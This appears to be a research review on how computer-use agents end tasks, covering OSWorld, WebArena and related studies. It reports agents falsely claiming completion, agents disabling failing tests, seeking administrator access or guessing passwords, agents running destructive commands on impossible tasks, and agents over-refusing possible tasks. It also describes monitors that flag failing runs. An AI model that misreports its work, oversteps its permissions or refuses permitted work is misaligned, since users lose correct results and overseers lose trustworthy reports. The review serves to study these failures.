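These failures are hard to sort partly because many web tasks ask for information, and an agent can give an answer from any page. One of Pan and colleagues' agents had to check the rating and user reviews of the game Deathloop on the website IGN, but it ended up on IGN's own review article. In *WebXSkill* (2026), which gives agents reusable procedures for websites, the most common failure on WebArena was to complete the procedure correctly and then report the wrong answer.

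These wrong answers are false completions, but the second kind can't usefully be called an early stop, since the agent had already done the browsing. Wrong answers are also harder to detect afterwards than an unsaved address. A user can open the address book and see that the old address is still there, but a wrong answer leaves the website exactly as a right one would, so the user has to find the source page and reread it.

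A related problem occurs when an agent selects a filter, such as a price range, but the site doesn't apply it. The page still lists products, and the agent can pick the first one as if the filter had worked. In one of the WebArena-Lite runs, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped without running it.

Filters were also the main weakness of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. Operator had the highest success rate, 61.3%. Of its errors, 57.7% involved filters or sorting and 19.6% involved navigation. The remaining 22.7% were misunderstandings, rare cases and incomplete steps, such as not clicking Submit.

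This breakdown has no category for early stops or exhausted budgets. Incomplete steps make up at most 22.7% of Operator's errors, but some filter errors are early stops too. An agent that forgot to apply a filter was perhaps one click from success, but choosing the wrong price range is the same kind of mistake as saving 41 Mill Lane. Xue and colleagues describe premature stopping and redundant repetition in the other five agents as reactions to uncertainty or interruptions, but give no rate for either.

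Operator's behaviour offers some support for checking before stopping. It routinely reread the requirements and corrected missing filters, and its successful runs took 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed. It spent as long as 44 minutes on some difficult tasks. However, its failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones, and the same was true of two other agents, so a long run by one of these agents more often indicated trouble than careful checking.

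Continuing can also do harm outside the browser. A click on a web page can place an order, send a message or move money, and closing the page does not reverse it. If an agent clicks "Buy" and the confirmation page fails to load, the order may not exist when the agent reports success, but clicking "Buy" again may charge the user for a second order. Checking the order history first would usually prevent both mistakes.

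Benchmarks provide little evidence about this risk. Pan and colleagues leave out tasks that require a login or an irreversible action. Kerboua and colleagues include tasks that change data, but they reset each application before every task. Resetting helps make the test fair, but it also means that no one ever receives a duplicate order.

An agent in doubt could also ask the user. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents signal success, failure or a need to ask the user. People submitted their own web and desktop tasks, watched two anonymous agents attempt each one and voted for the better agent, producing 2,201 usable votes. They tended to prefer agents that made meaningful partial progress and asked sensible questions, even when the agents didn't finish the task. Wang and colleagues also found that agents asked for clarification too rarely.

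## OSWorld: false completion claims and loops on the desktop

OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. Its tasks involve a web browser, office programs, an image editor, email, a media player, a code editor and the Ubuntu operating system. About a quarter of them need several applications. Eight of the 369 tasks require a Google Drive account, so many studies run only the other 361. The human reference score is 72.4%, and the best agents have passed it. In August 2026 the public leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

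### How the runs end

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports how all 361 runs ended for an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent checks whether the task is possible, writes a plan, then operates the desktop for up to 100 steps. It solved 290 tasks, scoring at least 0.99 out of 1 on each, and failed the other 71.

| How the run ended | Solved | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
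| Completion claim | 267 | 64 |
| Agent refused the task as infeasible | 20 | 0 |
| Step limit reached | not reported | 6 |
| Model provider's content filter stopped the run | 0 | 1 |
| No claim, ending not reported | 3 | 0 |

In nine out of ten failures, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task. Claim precision was 80.7% (267 of 331 claims), so about one in five of its success messages would have misled the user.

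Of the 23 solved runs without a completion claim, 20 must be correct refusals, which the agent makes within its first step and OSWorld counts as solved. Only the other three could be overdue runs like those SeeAct produced on phones, where the agent finishes the task but keeps going until the harness stops it. Since the endings of those three are unknown, SPA-Bench's overdue rate for this agent could be anything from 0 of 6 to 3 of 9. Either way, such runs were rare for this agent.

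Seven of the 64 false completions were not strictly premature, because they came on infeasible tasks that the agent had failed to refuse and that more steps could not have completed. One of the 71 failures scored 0 only because the benchmark's checking program crashed, so one of the claims counted as false may have been true.

In about 9,100 model calls, the agent never used its action for declaring failure. The prompt for the stage that operates the desktop reserves this action for unrecoverable errors and includes an instruction not to question the earlier feasibility check. With different instructions, the agent might have admitted failure in some of the cases where it falsely claimed completion.

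### Late claims are the least reliable

This agent's failures were longer than its successes, with a median of 23 steps against 10, so "premature" here doesn't mean a short run. Its completion claims were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when made after more than 50. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the agent judged completion equally well at every length. The figures therefore don't show that extra steps damaged its judgement.

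In some of these runs the agent seems to have noticed that it was stuck. In one browser task its reasoning included "Wait, I've been going in circles", and it claimed completion after 31 steps. In an image-editing task it suspected that it was repeatedly toggling the same checkboxes, and it claimed completion after 98 steps. In runs like these the agent makes both errors, continuing futilely and then falsely claiming completion, but a count of how runs end records only the second. In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent acknowledged no obstacle.

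Kumar and colleagues also read the six failures that reached the step limit. Four were loops. In three, the agent reopened the same pivot-table wizard in a spreadsheet about every 15 steps, and in the fourth it retyped the same piece of code five times. The other two runs were still making varied progress, so a higher limit might have helped them. It probably wouldn't have helped many other runs, because the agent had solved 77.0% of the tasks by step 50 and the next 50 steps added only 3.3 percentage points.

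Even these loops were hard to detect automatically. A rule that detected recurring sequences of three actions agreed with human review on 12 of 15 long runs. It flagged legitimate repetition, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through several wrong approaches without repeating an exact sequence.

### A weaker agent on the same tasks

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, attempted the same tasks with the same 100-step limit and solved 113. It claimed completion 214 times and was wrong 118 times, for a claim precision of 44.9%. Another 147 runs reached the step limit, 15 of them in the correct state, which makes its overdue rate 10.2%. (The counts disagree by two runs, probably because of different thresholds for success.)

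Kumar and colleagues report that this weaker agent declared failure 142 times while the stronger one never did, and they conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. This is doubtful because the 214 claims and the 147 runs that reached the limit already add up to 361. The declared failures therefore appear to be runs that ran out of steps, which doesn't show that the agent decided to give up.

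A different comparison does support part of their concern. The stronger agent claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failures, or 90%, and UI-TARS in 118 of 248, or 48%. The stronger agent's better claim precision comes from solving more tasks, as M3A's did on phones. Suppose it had solved only 113 tasks but had kept its habits, claiming completion after the same shares of successes and failures:

correct claims = 113 × 267/290 ≈ 104

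false claims = 248 × 64/71 ≈ 224

claim precision = 104 / (104 + 224) ≈ 32%

That is well below UI-TARS's 44.9%. The calculation assumes the agent would behave the same way on tasks it currently solves but would then fail, which may not be true. The two agents also run on different software with different prompts, so we can't attribute the difference to the models alone.

### Making the agent prove that it has finished

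If most failures end in a false claim of completion, one remedy is to make such claims harder to submit. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, first published April 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a framework that tries to do this and to break loops, and that can run on different models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 77.5% on the 361 tasks.

The completion check begins at the first step, when the agent turns the instruction into one to three success criteria that it could observe on the screen, such as a file name in a list or the position of a switch. If the task specifies an exact value, such as a font size or colour, the agent has to find that value on the screen or in the output of code it ran, and can't rely on the result looking right. At every step the agent updates the status of each criterion using visible evidence. Once all of them hold and the screen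 is stable, it must claim completion immediately, without tidying up. This rule should also discourage the agent from continuing to work after it has finished.

The claim then goes to a judge, a separate call to the same model that receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. The judge requires visible confirmation of anything the agent saved, exported or sent, and is prompted to prefer wrongly rejecting a finished task to wrongly accepting an unfinished one. If it approves the claim but also lists missing steps or expresses doubt, the software changes the approval to a rejection. The run ends only if the claim is approved. Otherwise, the judge's reasons go into the agent's history and the run continues.

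In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to turn a presentation's barely visible slide number red. The agent changed the colour on one master slide, the template that other slides inherit from, and claimed completion. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent then requested a short tutorial from a search tool, and the tutorial mentioned that a presentation can have several master slides. The agent found a second one, changed the colour on both and claimed completion again. The judge rejected this claim because the file was still unsaved, then accepted after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

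The first rejection probably mattered more for the score than the second. Without the first, the visible number would have stayed grey. The second caught a missing save, which OSWorld's harness sometimes makes up for.

### Breaking loops

The loop breaker runs after every action. It keeps two counts, where a_t is the action at step t, o_t is the screen before it, and ≈ means that two screens look nearly the same:

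repeated actions = number of i in {t−1, t} with a_i = a_t and o_{i+1} ≈ o_i

repeated screens = number of i in {t−2, t−1, t} with o_i ≈ o_t

When the agent has tried the same action twice without visible effect, it must interact in a different way, for example by using a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut. When the count of repeated screens reaches 3, it must change its whole strategy, for example by editing the file with code instead of searching the menus. Counting repeats misses longer cycles, so a model is also given the recent history after each action and outputs "keep" or "switch". If the output is "switch", the harness prompts the agent to choose a different action from the one it has been repeating.

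Han and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and didn't test other values. *CANDID* uses a different loop detector with small models. Lowering its required number of repeats from three to two erased nearly all of the benefit for one model, probably because the detector began to interrupt useful repetition.

With a budget of 100 steps, the loop breaker cut the share of steps spent in loops from 3.2% to 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from Google. Sonnet's success rate barely changed, from 71.63% to 71.67%, while Flash's rose from 66.95% to 68.77%. There was little to gain because these agents spent so few steps in loops even without the loop breaker.

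The completion check also had a modest effect at 100 steps. It reduced Sonnet's false completions from 105 to 91 and raised its success rate from 68.81% to 71.67%. Flash's false completions fell from 102 to 100, and its success rate rose from 67.34% to 68.77%. Even with the check, 92% of Sonnet's failures and 86% of Flash's ended in a false claim, perhaps partly because the agent's prompt forbids it to let a run expire without a final action, which pushes an agent that is short of steps to declare something.

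### Whether the check trades early stops for exhausted budgets

At 50 steps, the completion check made Gemini 3 Flash worse, lowering its success rate from 66.00% to 63.14%. The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of what happened. Han and colleagues give the number of false claims, the share of failed runs that ended in one, and the claim precision. From these:

failed runs = false claims / share of failed runs with a false claim

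all claims = false claims / (1 − claim precision)

With the check and a 50-step budget, Flash made 72 false completion claims, which were 52.6% of its failures. It therefore failed about 137 runs, 65 of them without claiming completion. Its claim precision was 74.6%, so it made about 283 claims, 211 of them correct. The table gives the same calculation for each model and budget, and the value before each arrow is for the version without the check.

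| Model and step budget | False claims | Correct claims | Failures without a claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps | 73 → 63 | 216 → 226 | 63 → 63 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 → 86 | 239 → 250 | 13 → 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 → 91 | 240 → 252 | 5 → 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 → 28 | 194 → 150 | 100 → 176 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 → 72 | 233 → 211 | 24 → 65 |
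| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 → 100 | 236 → 237 | 9 → 16 |

For Sonnet, the check seems to have worked as intended. False claims fell by 10 to 14 and correct claims rose by about as much, with few extra failures of other kinds. For Flash at 50 steps, the check removed 25 false claims but also 22 correct ones, and failures without a claim rose by 41. At 15 steps, it removed more correct claims than false ones.

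When steps are scarce, the completion check involves a tradeoff for the less efficient model, probably because checking uses up steps. On a sample of 60 tasks with a 100-step budget, adding only the completion check to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3.

Raising the step budget has the opposite effect. Without the check, going from 15 to 100 steps cut the number of tasks Flash failed without claiming completion from 100 to 9, but raised its false completion claims from 63 to 102. With more steps, Flash completed some of the tasks it had visibly failed at 15 steps, but failed others and reported them as successes. *CANDID* describes the same shift in small models given more steps.

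These numbers don't show how many runs hit the step limit. A run that failed without a completion claim may have hit it, but the agent may also have crashed or declared the task impossible, and there is no separate count of each. The numbers also don't show why Flash lost 22 correct claims at 50 steps. The judge may have rejected finished work, in which case a more lenient judge would help, or the agent may have spent its steps on checking and never finished, in which case a higher step limit would help.

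The reconstruction is also rough. For Flash, the counts differ from the published success rates by several runs under any definition of failure, so the small differences at 100 steps mean little. The differences at 15 and 50 steps are too large for this mismatch to explain.

The loss at 50 steps did not recur on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, where the check raised Flash's success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% with the same step budget. Most of the gain came from office tasks, where the rate rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. Han and colleagues don't explain why the effect is so much better on Windows than on Ubuntu.

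### An alarm during the run

A monitor can watch for trouble during a run instead of testing the agent's claim of completion. Kumar and colleagues added one such monitor, CURA, to their agent without changing the agent itself. At each step, CURA combines six signals into a score S_t, including the amount of text the model produces, phrases such as "try again", and returns to screens it has already visited. It accumulates the score as W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5) and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold calibrated on successful runs. The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the successes. Flagging every run that reached step 40 caught 33.8% of failures at almost the same false-alarm rate, so much of the alarm's power comes from failed runs being long. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks with several applications,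 but none of the five in the word processor and media player, where the agent tended to fail quickly and with few signs of trouble. Ending a run just because of an alarm is also risky. With a threshold that flagged 10% of successes, doing so saved 27% of all steps but cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. A better use of the alarm is to call in a stronger model, which in some runs instructed the agent to stop revising work it had already finished.

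### Fewer early stops, more loops

Two later studies test termination checks on models small enough to run on a single machine, and both report figures that separate the two errors. In *LocalLSTC*, Li, Paik and Sui (2026) built a framework that keeps an explicit record of the current subgoal, the evidence collected and any recent problems, so the model doesn't have to infer them from a long history. When the agent wants to finish, the same model compares the first and latest screenshots, reads the history and answers pass or fail, and it must answer fail if it is uncertain. A rejected claim sends the agent back to work but also counts as a stall. Three stalls in a row end the run as a failure, which limits how long the agent can keep making claims that the check rejects.

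Li and colleagues compared this with four other frameworks on all 369 tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B to plan the actions in each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled the problems still unresolved at the end of each run. An "unsupported stop" means the agent stopped without enough evidence that it had completed the task. A "loop" means it repeated essentially the same action after evidence that the action wasn't working. One run can have both labels.

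| Framework | Runs with an unsupported stop | Runs with a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S3 | 64.8% | 11.7% |
| HiSA | 51.2% | 14.1% |
| GTA1 | 49.1% | 26.3% |
| CoAct-1 | 47.2% | 27.4% |
| LocalLSTC | 26.6% | 28.5% |

Ranking the five frameworks by how often they loop gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how often they make unsupported stops. The expected trade-off therefore appears in all ten pairs of frameworks on OSWorld, compared with 12 of 21 pairs of agents on SPA-Bench. If the two rankings were unrelated, an exact reversal would occur by chance only once in 120 times. Part of the pattern is mechanical, because an agent that loops until its budget runs out cannot stop too early.

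LocalLSTC's rate of unsupported stops was 20.6 points lower than CoAct-1's, while its loop rate was only 1.1 points higher. LocalLSTC also solved 47.6% of tasks, compared with an average of 35.2% for the other four.

The model's labels for unsupported stops are less reliable than its labels for loops. Two researchers independently labelled 185 of the runs without knowing which framework had produced them. One agreed with 61% of the model's unsupported-stop labels and the other with 48%, compared with 88% and 74% of its loop labels. The true rates of unsupported stops are therefore probably lower than those in the table. If the model over-reported them about equally for every framework, the frameworks' ranking would stay the same.

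Removing the final check from LocalLSTC lowered its success rate from 47.6% to 44.7% and its average run length from 26.1 to 24.1 steps. Li and colleagues don't report failure labels for that version, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction in unsupported stops comes from the check and how much from the better record of progress.

*CANDID* uses a simpler final check. When the agent proposes to finish, the harness samples four more proposals from the same model for the same screen. It lets the agent stop only if all the valid proposals agree. Otherwise the agent carries out one of the proposals that would continue the task. A separate mechanism detects loops and chooses an action that differs from the repeated one. The table shows average counts over repeated sets of 361 runs.

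| Model and method | False completions | Runs that reached the step limit | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA-7B, 100 steps, no check | 241 | 19 | 26.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B, majority must agree | 232 | 29 | 27.2% |
| OpenCUA-7B, all must agree | 172 | 65 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 50 steps, no check | 97 | 135 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, unanimity and loop recovery | 105 | 117 | 38.8% |
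| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, sampling at every step | 44 | 239 | 23.5% |

OpenCUA-7B mostly failed by claiming completion too readily. Requiring unanimity removed about 70 false completions and added about 45 runs that reached the step limit, but the success rate still rose by 4.5 points.

By contrast, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without either mechanism ran out of steps more often than it made false completion claims. With both mechanisms, fewer of its runs reached the step limit, but it made slightly more false claims. Presumably, some runs that escaped a loop then ended in a false claim.

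Of the three versions, the one that sampled several proposals at every step had by far the fewest false completions but also the lowest success rate. It reached the step limit in about two thirds of its runs, which a count of false completions doesn't measure.

*CANDID* also tests a judge modelled on VLAA-GUI's, again with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The success rate fell from 35.3% to 34.2%. In runs that failed, the judge accepted 95 of 112 proposals to finish, and after a rejection the agent often proposed to finish again. The unanimity rule was only somewhat stricter, accepting 101 of 137. In both cases the model was checking its own work, and a small model that misreads the screen when it acts may misread it again when it judges.

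## Impossible and conflicting tasks, where stopping is the right answer

Stopping before a task is finished is a mistake only if the task was possible. In the address example, an agent that reports that the shop doesn't allow the change is correct if that's true, but has stopped too early if it just missed the Save button. Counting both cases as early stops would favour an agent that never declines a task, even though on an impossible task such an agent can only falsely claim success or keep going pointlessly.

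### An instruction that made GPT-4 give up

The WebArena web benchmark (2023) includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a shop's phone number when its site doesn't list one. The correct answer is that the information isn't available. When instructed in its prompt to stop if it believed a task was impossible, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible.

The WebArena researchers then removed the instruction and ran the test again. Their percentages fit 36 impossible tasks out of 812, which gives these counts:

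| Model and prompt | Possible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks declined (of 36) | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with the instruction | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 without it | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 with the instruction | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 without it | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

Without the instruction, GPT-4 completed 34 more possible tasks but correctly declined 12 fewer impossible ones. With it, GPT-4 had wrongly rejected about 426 possible tasks and correctly declined 28 impossible ones, so only about 6% of the tasks it called impossible actually were.

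GPT-4 would probably have failed most of those 426 tasks even if it hadn't rejected them. Without the instruction it completed only 101 possible tasks, so it must have failed at least 325 of the 426. In those cases it could fairly have said that it couldn't do the task, but not that the task was impossible. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines feasibility as depending on the task and its environment, and success as depending on the agent as well. An agent may find it hard to tell an impossible task from one it can't do, since a phone number it failed to find looks much like one that doesn't exist.

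GPT-3.5 did better with the instruction. Without it, the model tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run past the step limit, and it declined only three impossible tasks.

### Why a prompt that favours stopping cuts both ways

Suppose an agent estimates the probability q that its task is infeasible, and declines when q exceeds some threshold c. Then:

correct refusals = Pr(q > c | infeasible)

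wrongful refusals = Pr(q > c | feasible)

An instruction that makes the agent readier to stop lowers c. The rates of correct and wrongful refusals then usually both rise, and neither can fall. To refuse correctly more often without also refusing wrongly more often, the agent needs better evidence, so that its estimates for feasible and infeasible tasks overlap less. Real agents don't compute q this neatly, and a prompt can also make them examine the evidence more carefully. GPT-3.5 improved on both kinds of task, which suggests that this can happen, although its gain of three feasible tasks could be chance.

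Whether the instruction raises the overall score also depends on how many tasks are impossible. It raised GPT-4's success on impossible tasks by 33.3 percentage points and lowered it on possible ones by 4.4. If every task counts equally and a share p of them is impossible, effects of this size cancel out when 33.3p = 4.4(1 − p), so the instruction helps only when p is above about 12%. In WebArena, only 4.4% of tasks were impossible, so GPT-4's overall score fell.

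### Agents that act on impossible instructions

By default, most agents err in the opposite direction. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from existing phone-agent datasets to contain one of two kinds of conflict. In an instruction-internal conflict, the request contradicts itself, as in "click the delete button to save the file." The other kind is a conflict with the screen, where the request doesn't match what is visible, such as a request to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent sees a screenshot and must choose the next action. On a conflicting instruction, it succeeds only if it ends the task and reports failure.

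Ten unmodified models succeeded on fewer than 10% of the conflicting instructions on average, though they chose the right action on most feasible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at stopping, succeeding on 31% of self-contradictory instructions and 12% of those that didn't match the screen. GPT-5 succeeded on 4% and 1%. Some agents never checked whether the instruction made sense, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

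Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, found similar behaviour over whole desktop runs. They call it blind goal-directedness, meaning pursuing a goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. They tested nine models from 2025 or earlier on their 90-task benchmark, BLIND-ACT, with a limit of 15 steps. A language model judged whether each agent showed the behaviour, even if the agent failed to carry out the action. They also tried adding a contextual prompt, which told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider matters such as safety and feasibility. A second, reflective prompt also told it to pause and think before each step.

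| Task pattern (30 tasks each) | Standard prompt | Contextual prompt | Reflective prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing the context | 81.1% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| Assumptions under ambiguity | 74.0% | 64.4% | 58.9% |
| Contradictory or infeasible goals | 87.4% | 68.1% | 65.2% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 65.2% | 61.4% |

Stopping is often not the best response to these tasks, so the 80.8% average doesn't measure how often agents fail to stop. In one of the context tasks, the user asks the agent to upload code that contains secret keys, and the agent can remove the keys and upload the rest. In one of the ambiguous tasks, the user asks it to run "the script" in a folder that holds two, and it can read both before choosing. When an ambiguous request leaves out something only the user knows, such as how much money to send, the agent should stop and ask.

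The contradictory and infeasible goals are the most relevant to when an agent should stop. When asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, one agent sorted the channel by date and kept scrolling. When asked for a 20,000 GB swap partition on a much smaller disk, agents failed in the graphical interface and kept going with terminal commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start.

Researchers disagree about what an agent should do when a task is impossible. When a user asks for the air conditioning to be set to 160°F, Shayegani and colleagues accept an agent that sets it to 70°F instead. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, that substitution would be a failure. Reporting the problem seems safer when the agent has to guess what the user meant, but many users would be happy with 70°F.

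The true rate of failing to stop is probably lower than 87.4%. The judge also counted agents that began an impossible task, noticed the problem after a few steps and stopped, but human reviewers usually didn't count them. In a check of 16 GPT-4.1 runs on this pattern, the judge flagged ten and the reviewers seven.

The prompts helped some models far more than others. On contradictory and infeasible goals, the reflective prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 70.0% to 13.3%, but o4-mini's only from 93.3% to 76.6%. Shayegani and colleagues chose all 90 tasks because they tend to bring out the behaviour, so these results don't show whether the same prompts would make agents give up on ordinary work, as the WebArena instruction did.

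### Steering the model only when it detects a conflict

When Huang and colleagues told the models to check that an instruction made sense and matched the screen, GPT-5's success rate rose to 51% on self-contradictory instructions and 48% on those that didn't match the screen, and did not fall on feasible ones. OS-Atlas, a model trained to operate interfaces, gained about four points on conflicting instructions but lost nearly six on feasible ones.

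GPT-5 may have avoided the trade-off because these conflicts are visible in the instruction or the current screenshot. In WebArena, the agent often has to search a site to learn that something is missing, so it can more easily mistake an unfinished search for an impossible task. GPT-5 is also a much newer model than GPT-4, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference.

For models whose weights are public, Huang and colleagues combined the prompt with activation steering, which changes a model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside it, while it runs. They first ran each model on pairs of instructions, one feasible and one conflicting, and recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote an action. The typical difference within these pairs gives a direction, d, that signals a conflict. They then compared the hidden states when they forced the model's reply to end the task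 and when they forced it to click. This gives a second direction, v, that pushes the model towards stopping.

During use, the software compares the current hidden state h with the conflict direction for each of the two kinds of conflict. It intervenes only if at least one similarity exceeds a threshold:

m = 1 if cos(h, d₁) > θ₁ or cos(h, d₂) > θ₂, otherwise 0

h′ = h + mαv

Here α sets the strength of the steering. If neither threshold is passed, m is 0 and the steering has no effect. The table gives averages for the five models they steered.

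| Version | Correct stops on conflicting instructions | Correct actions on feasible instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 6.9% | 75.8% |
| Prompt only | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Prompt and gated steering | 58.6% | 73.2% |

When Huang and colleagues removed the gate and steered on every input, success on feasible instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Without the gate, the same push towards stopping also affects tasks that the agent should carry out.

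A small loss per action could still add up over a run, because a single wrongful stop ends it. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.4 points on feasible instructions. If that loss came entirely from wrongful stops, and these were independent from one step to the next, about 30% of ten-step runs would end too early. A small test of complete runs did not show this effect. The published averages imply that successes on 50 feasible tasks fell from 25 to 24, while correct stops on 50 conflicting tasks rose from one to 18. The conflicts in this test emerged only after several steps, and even with steering the agent missed nearly two thirds of them.

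### Checking feasibility before the first action

Another approach is to determine whether a task is possible before attempting it. The OSWorld agent that Kumar and colleagues studied starts with a feasibility check of up to 20 turns, in which it can inspect files and windows, run shell commands and search the web. It then either refuses the task or passes its findings to the planner.

This check rejected 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones. That suggests it would wrongly reject fewer than about 1% of feasible tasks in similar work. The share of infeasible tasks it catches is much less certain, at 74% with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 89%.

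A correct refusal cost less than one cent in model calls. The seven infeasible tasks that passed the check cost 37 cents each and took 31 steps on average. An ordinary feasible task cost 13 cents.

The check may have produced no false refusals partly because the software treats a task as feasible when the check reaches no verdict. This happened on 14 tasks, where the check ran out of turns. The default avoids rejecting feasible tasks, but it can let infeasible ones through, and the later stages get no indication that the check was inconclusive. The check can also change the environment it inspects, since it has tools for clicking through the interface. In one run it left a temporary file on the desktop and an application open.

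An early check can't catch every obstacle, and this agent responded badly to those it found later. In one operating-system task, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and then claimed it had completed the task.

### When the agent has seen enough to stop

That agent noticed the problem and still didn't stop, which is a different failure from never noticing. Shayegani and colleagues tried to separate the two by reading GPT-4.1's runs. The agent had recognized the harm or contradiction in only nine of the 76 runs that showed blind goal-directedness. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues found a larger gap between noticing a problem and responding correctly in terminal tasks. Their agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks but handled only 26 correctly, meaning it declined for the right reason and didn't fake a result.

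To study when agents stop, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then broke the environment in one of twelve ways. For each lasting obstacle, they specified in advance what an agent must observe before it has enough evidence to stop. In one run, the source folder was read-only and belonged to the administrator account. By step 5, the agent had seen its edit refused, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It had enough evidence that it needed outside help, but it tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and ran out of steps.

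This evidence point, written t*, separates the two errors. When a task needs outside help, an agent that hands it over before t* has stopped too early, and one that continues past t* has run too long. Obstacles that clear after a retry or two have no t*, and an agent that hands over without retrying has also stopped too early.

When eight models faced obstacles that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs reached t*, the point at which the run's history contained the evidence for stopping. They reached it at step 7.5 on average, but the models then made about 39 more tool calls, and a third of the runs used up the 80-step budget. The models could have stopped honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so they didn't continue because they had no way to end the run. They may not have understood the evidence, though, since t* only marks when it was present in the history.

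Chen, Zhao and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after t* fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Unsafe requests after t*, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, fell from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%.

The tool also caused some early stops. In ten of roughly 1,600 runs with a temporary fault, the agent handed over an empty patch although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The overall average does not show this concentration in one model.

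Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the tool, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a monitor that reminded it to review its options once the run showed a recognizable pattern of failures. On a separate set of tasks, handovers at lasting obstacles rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, while success on unobstructed tasks barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.0%. Like the steering gate, the monitor intervenes only after signs of trouble, which probably explains why success on ordinary tasks fell so little.

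### Measuring refusals on both kinds of task

An agent that refuses too much can look perceptive if it is tested only on infeasible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing a software tool that each one needed, then measured how often nine models judged these tasks feasible and continued. The rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

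Cheng and colleagues take GPT-5.5's low rate as a sign that it is better at telling solvable tasks from infeasible ones. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a model that refused everything would score 0%. On the original, feasible tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the two models that continued least often, also had the lowest success rates, 51.1% and 50.1%. The other seven scored between 56.5% and 59.6%. The success rates don't show whether the two models refused some tasks they could have done or were just worse at doing them.

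Chen, Hayashi and colleagues tested the effect of optimizing an agent only for correct refusals. They used an automated search to rewrite the agent's prompts and control software, leaving the model unchanged, and ran a separate search that also rewarded completing feasible tasks. They tested the results on new customer-service tasks for an online shop, 32 blocked and 32 feasible, with one run per task.

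The version selected only for refusals handled eight blocked tasks correctly, no more than before the search, and completed nine feasible tasks, down from 19. The version selected for both handled ten blocked tasks correctly, completed 19 feasible tasks and refused no feasible ones.

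## VIGIL: scoring the result and the closing report separately

VIGIL, a benchmark published in May 2026, tests agents in simulated houses rather than on computers. Its scoring method would also suit computer-use agents because, unlike a single success rate, it scores whether the agent completed the task separately from whether its closing report was correct.

### Stopping in robot navigation

Navigation researchers faced this problem years earlier. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced a test in which an agent follows written directions through scanned buildings and succeeds only if it chooses to stop within three metres of the goal. The paper also reported success under an "oracle" stopping rule, which scores each run as if the agent had stopped at the closest point to the goal on its path. In unfamiliar buildings, the agent succeeded in 20.4% of runs, or 26.6% under the oracle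 rule. For people, the rates were 86.4% and 90.2%.

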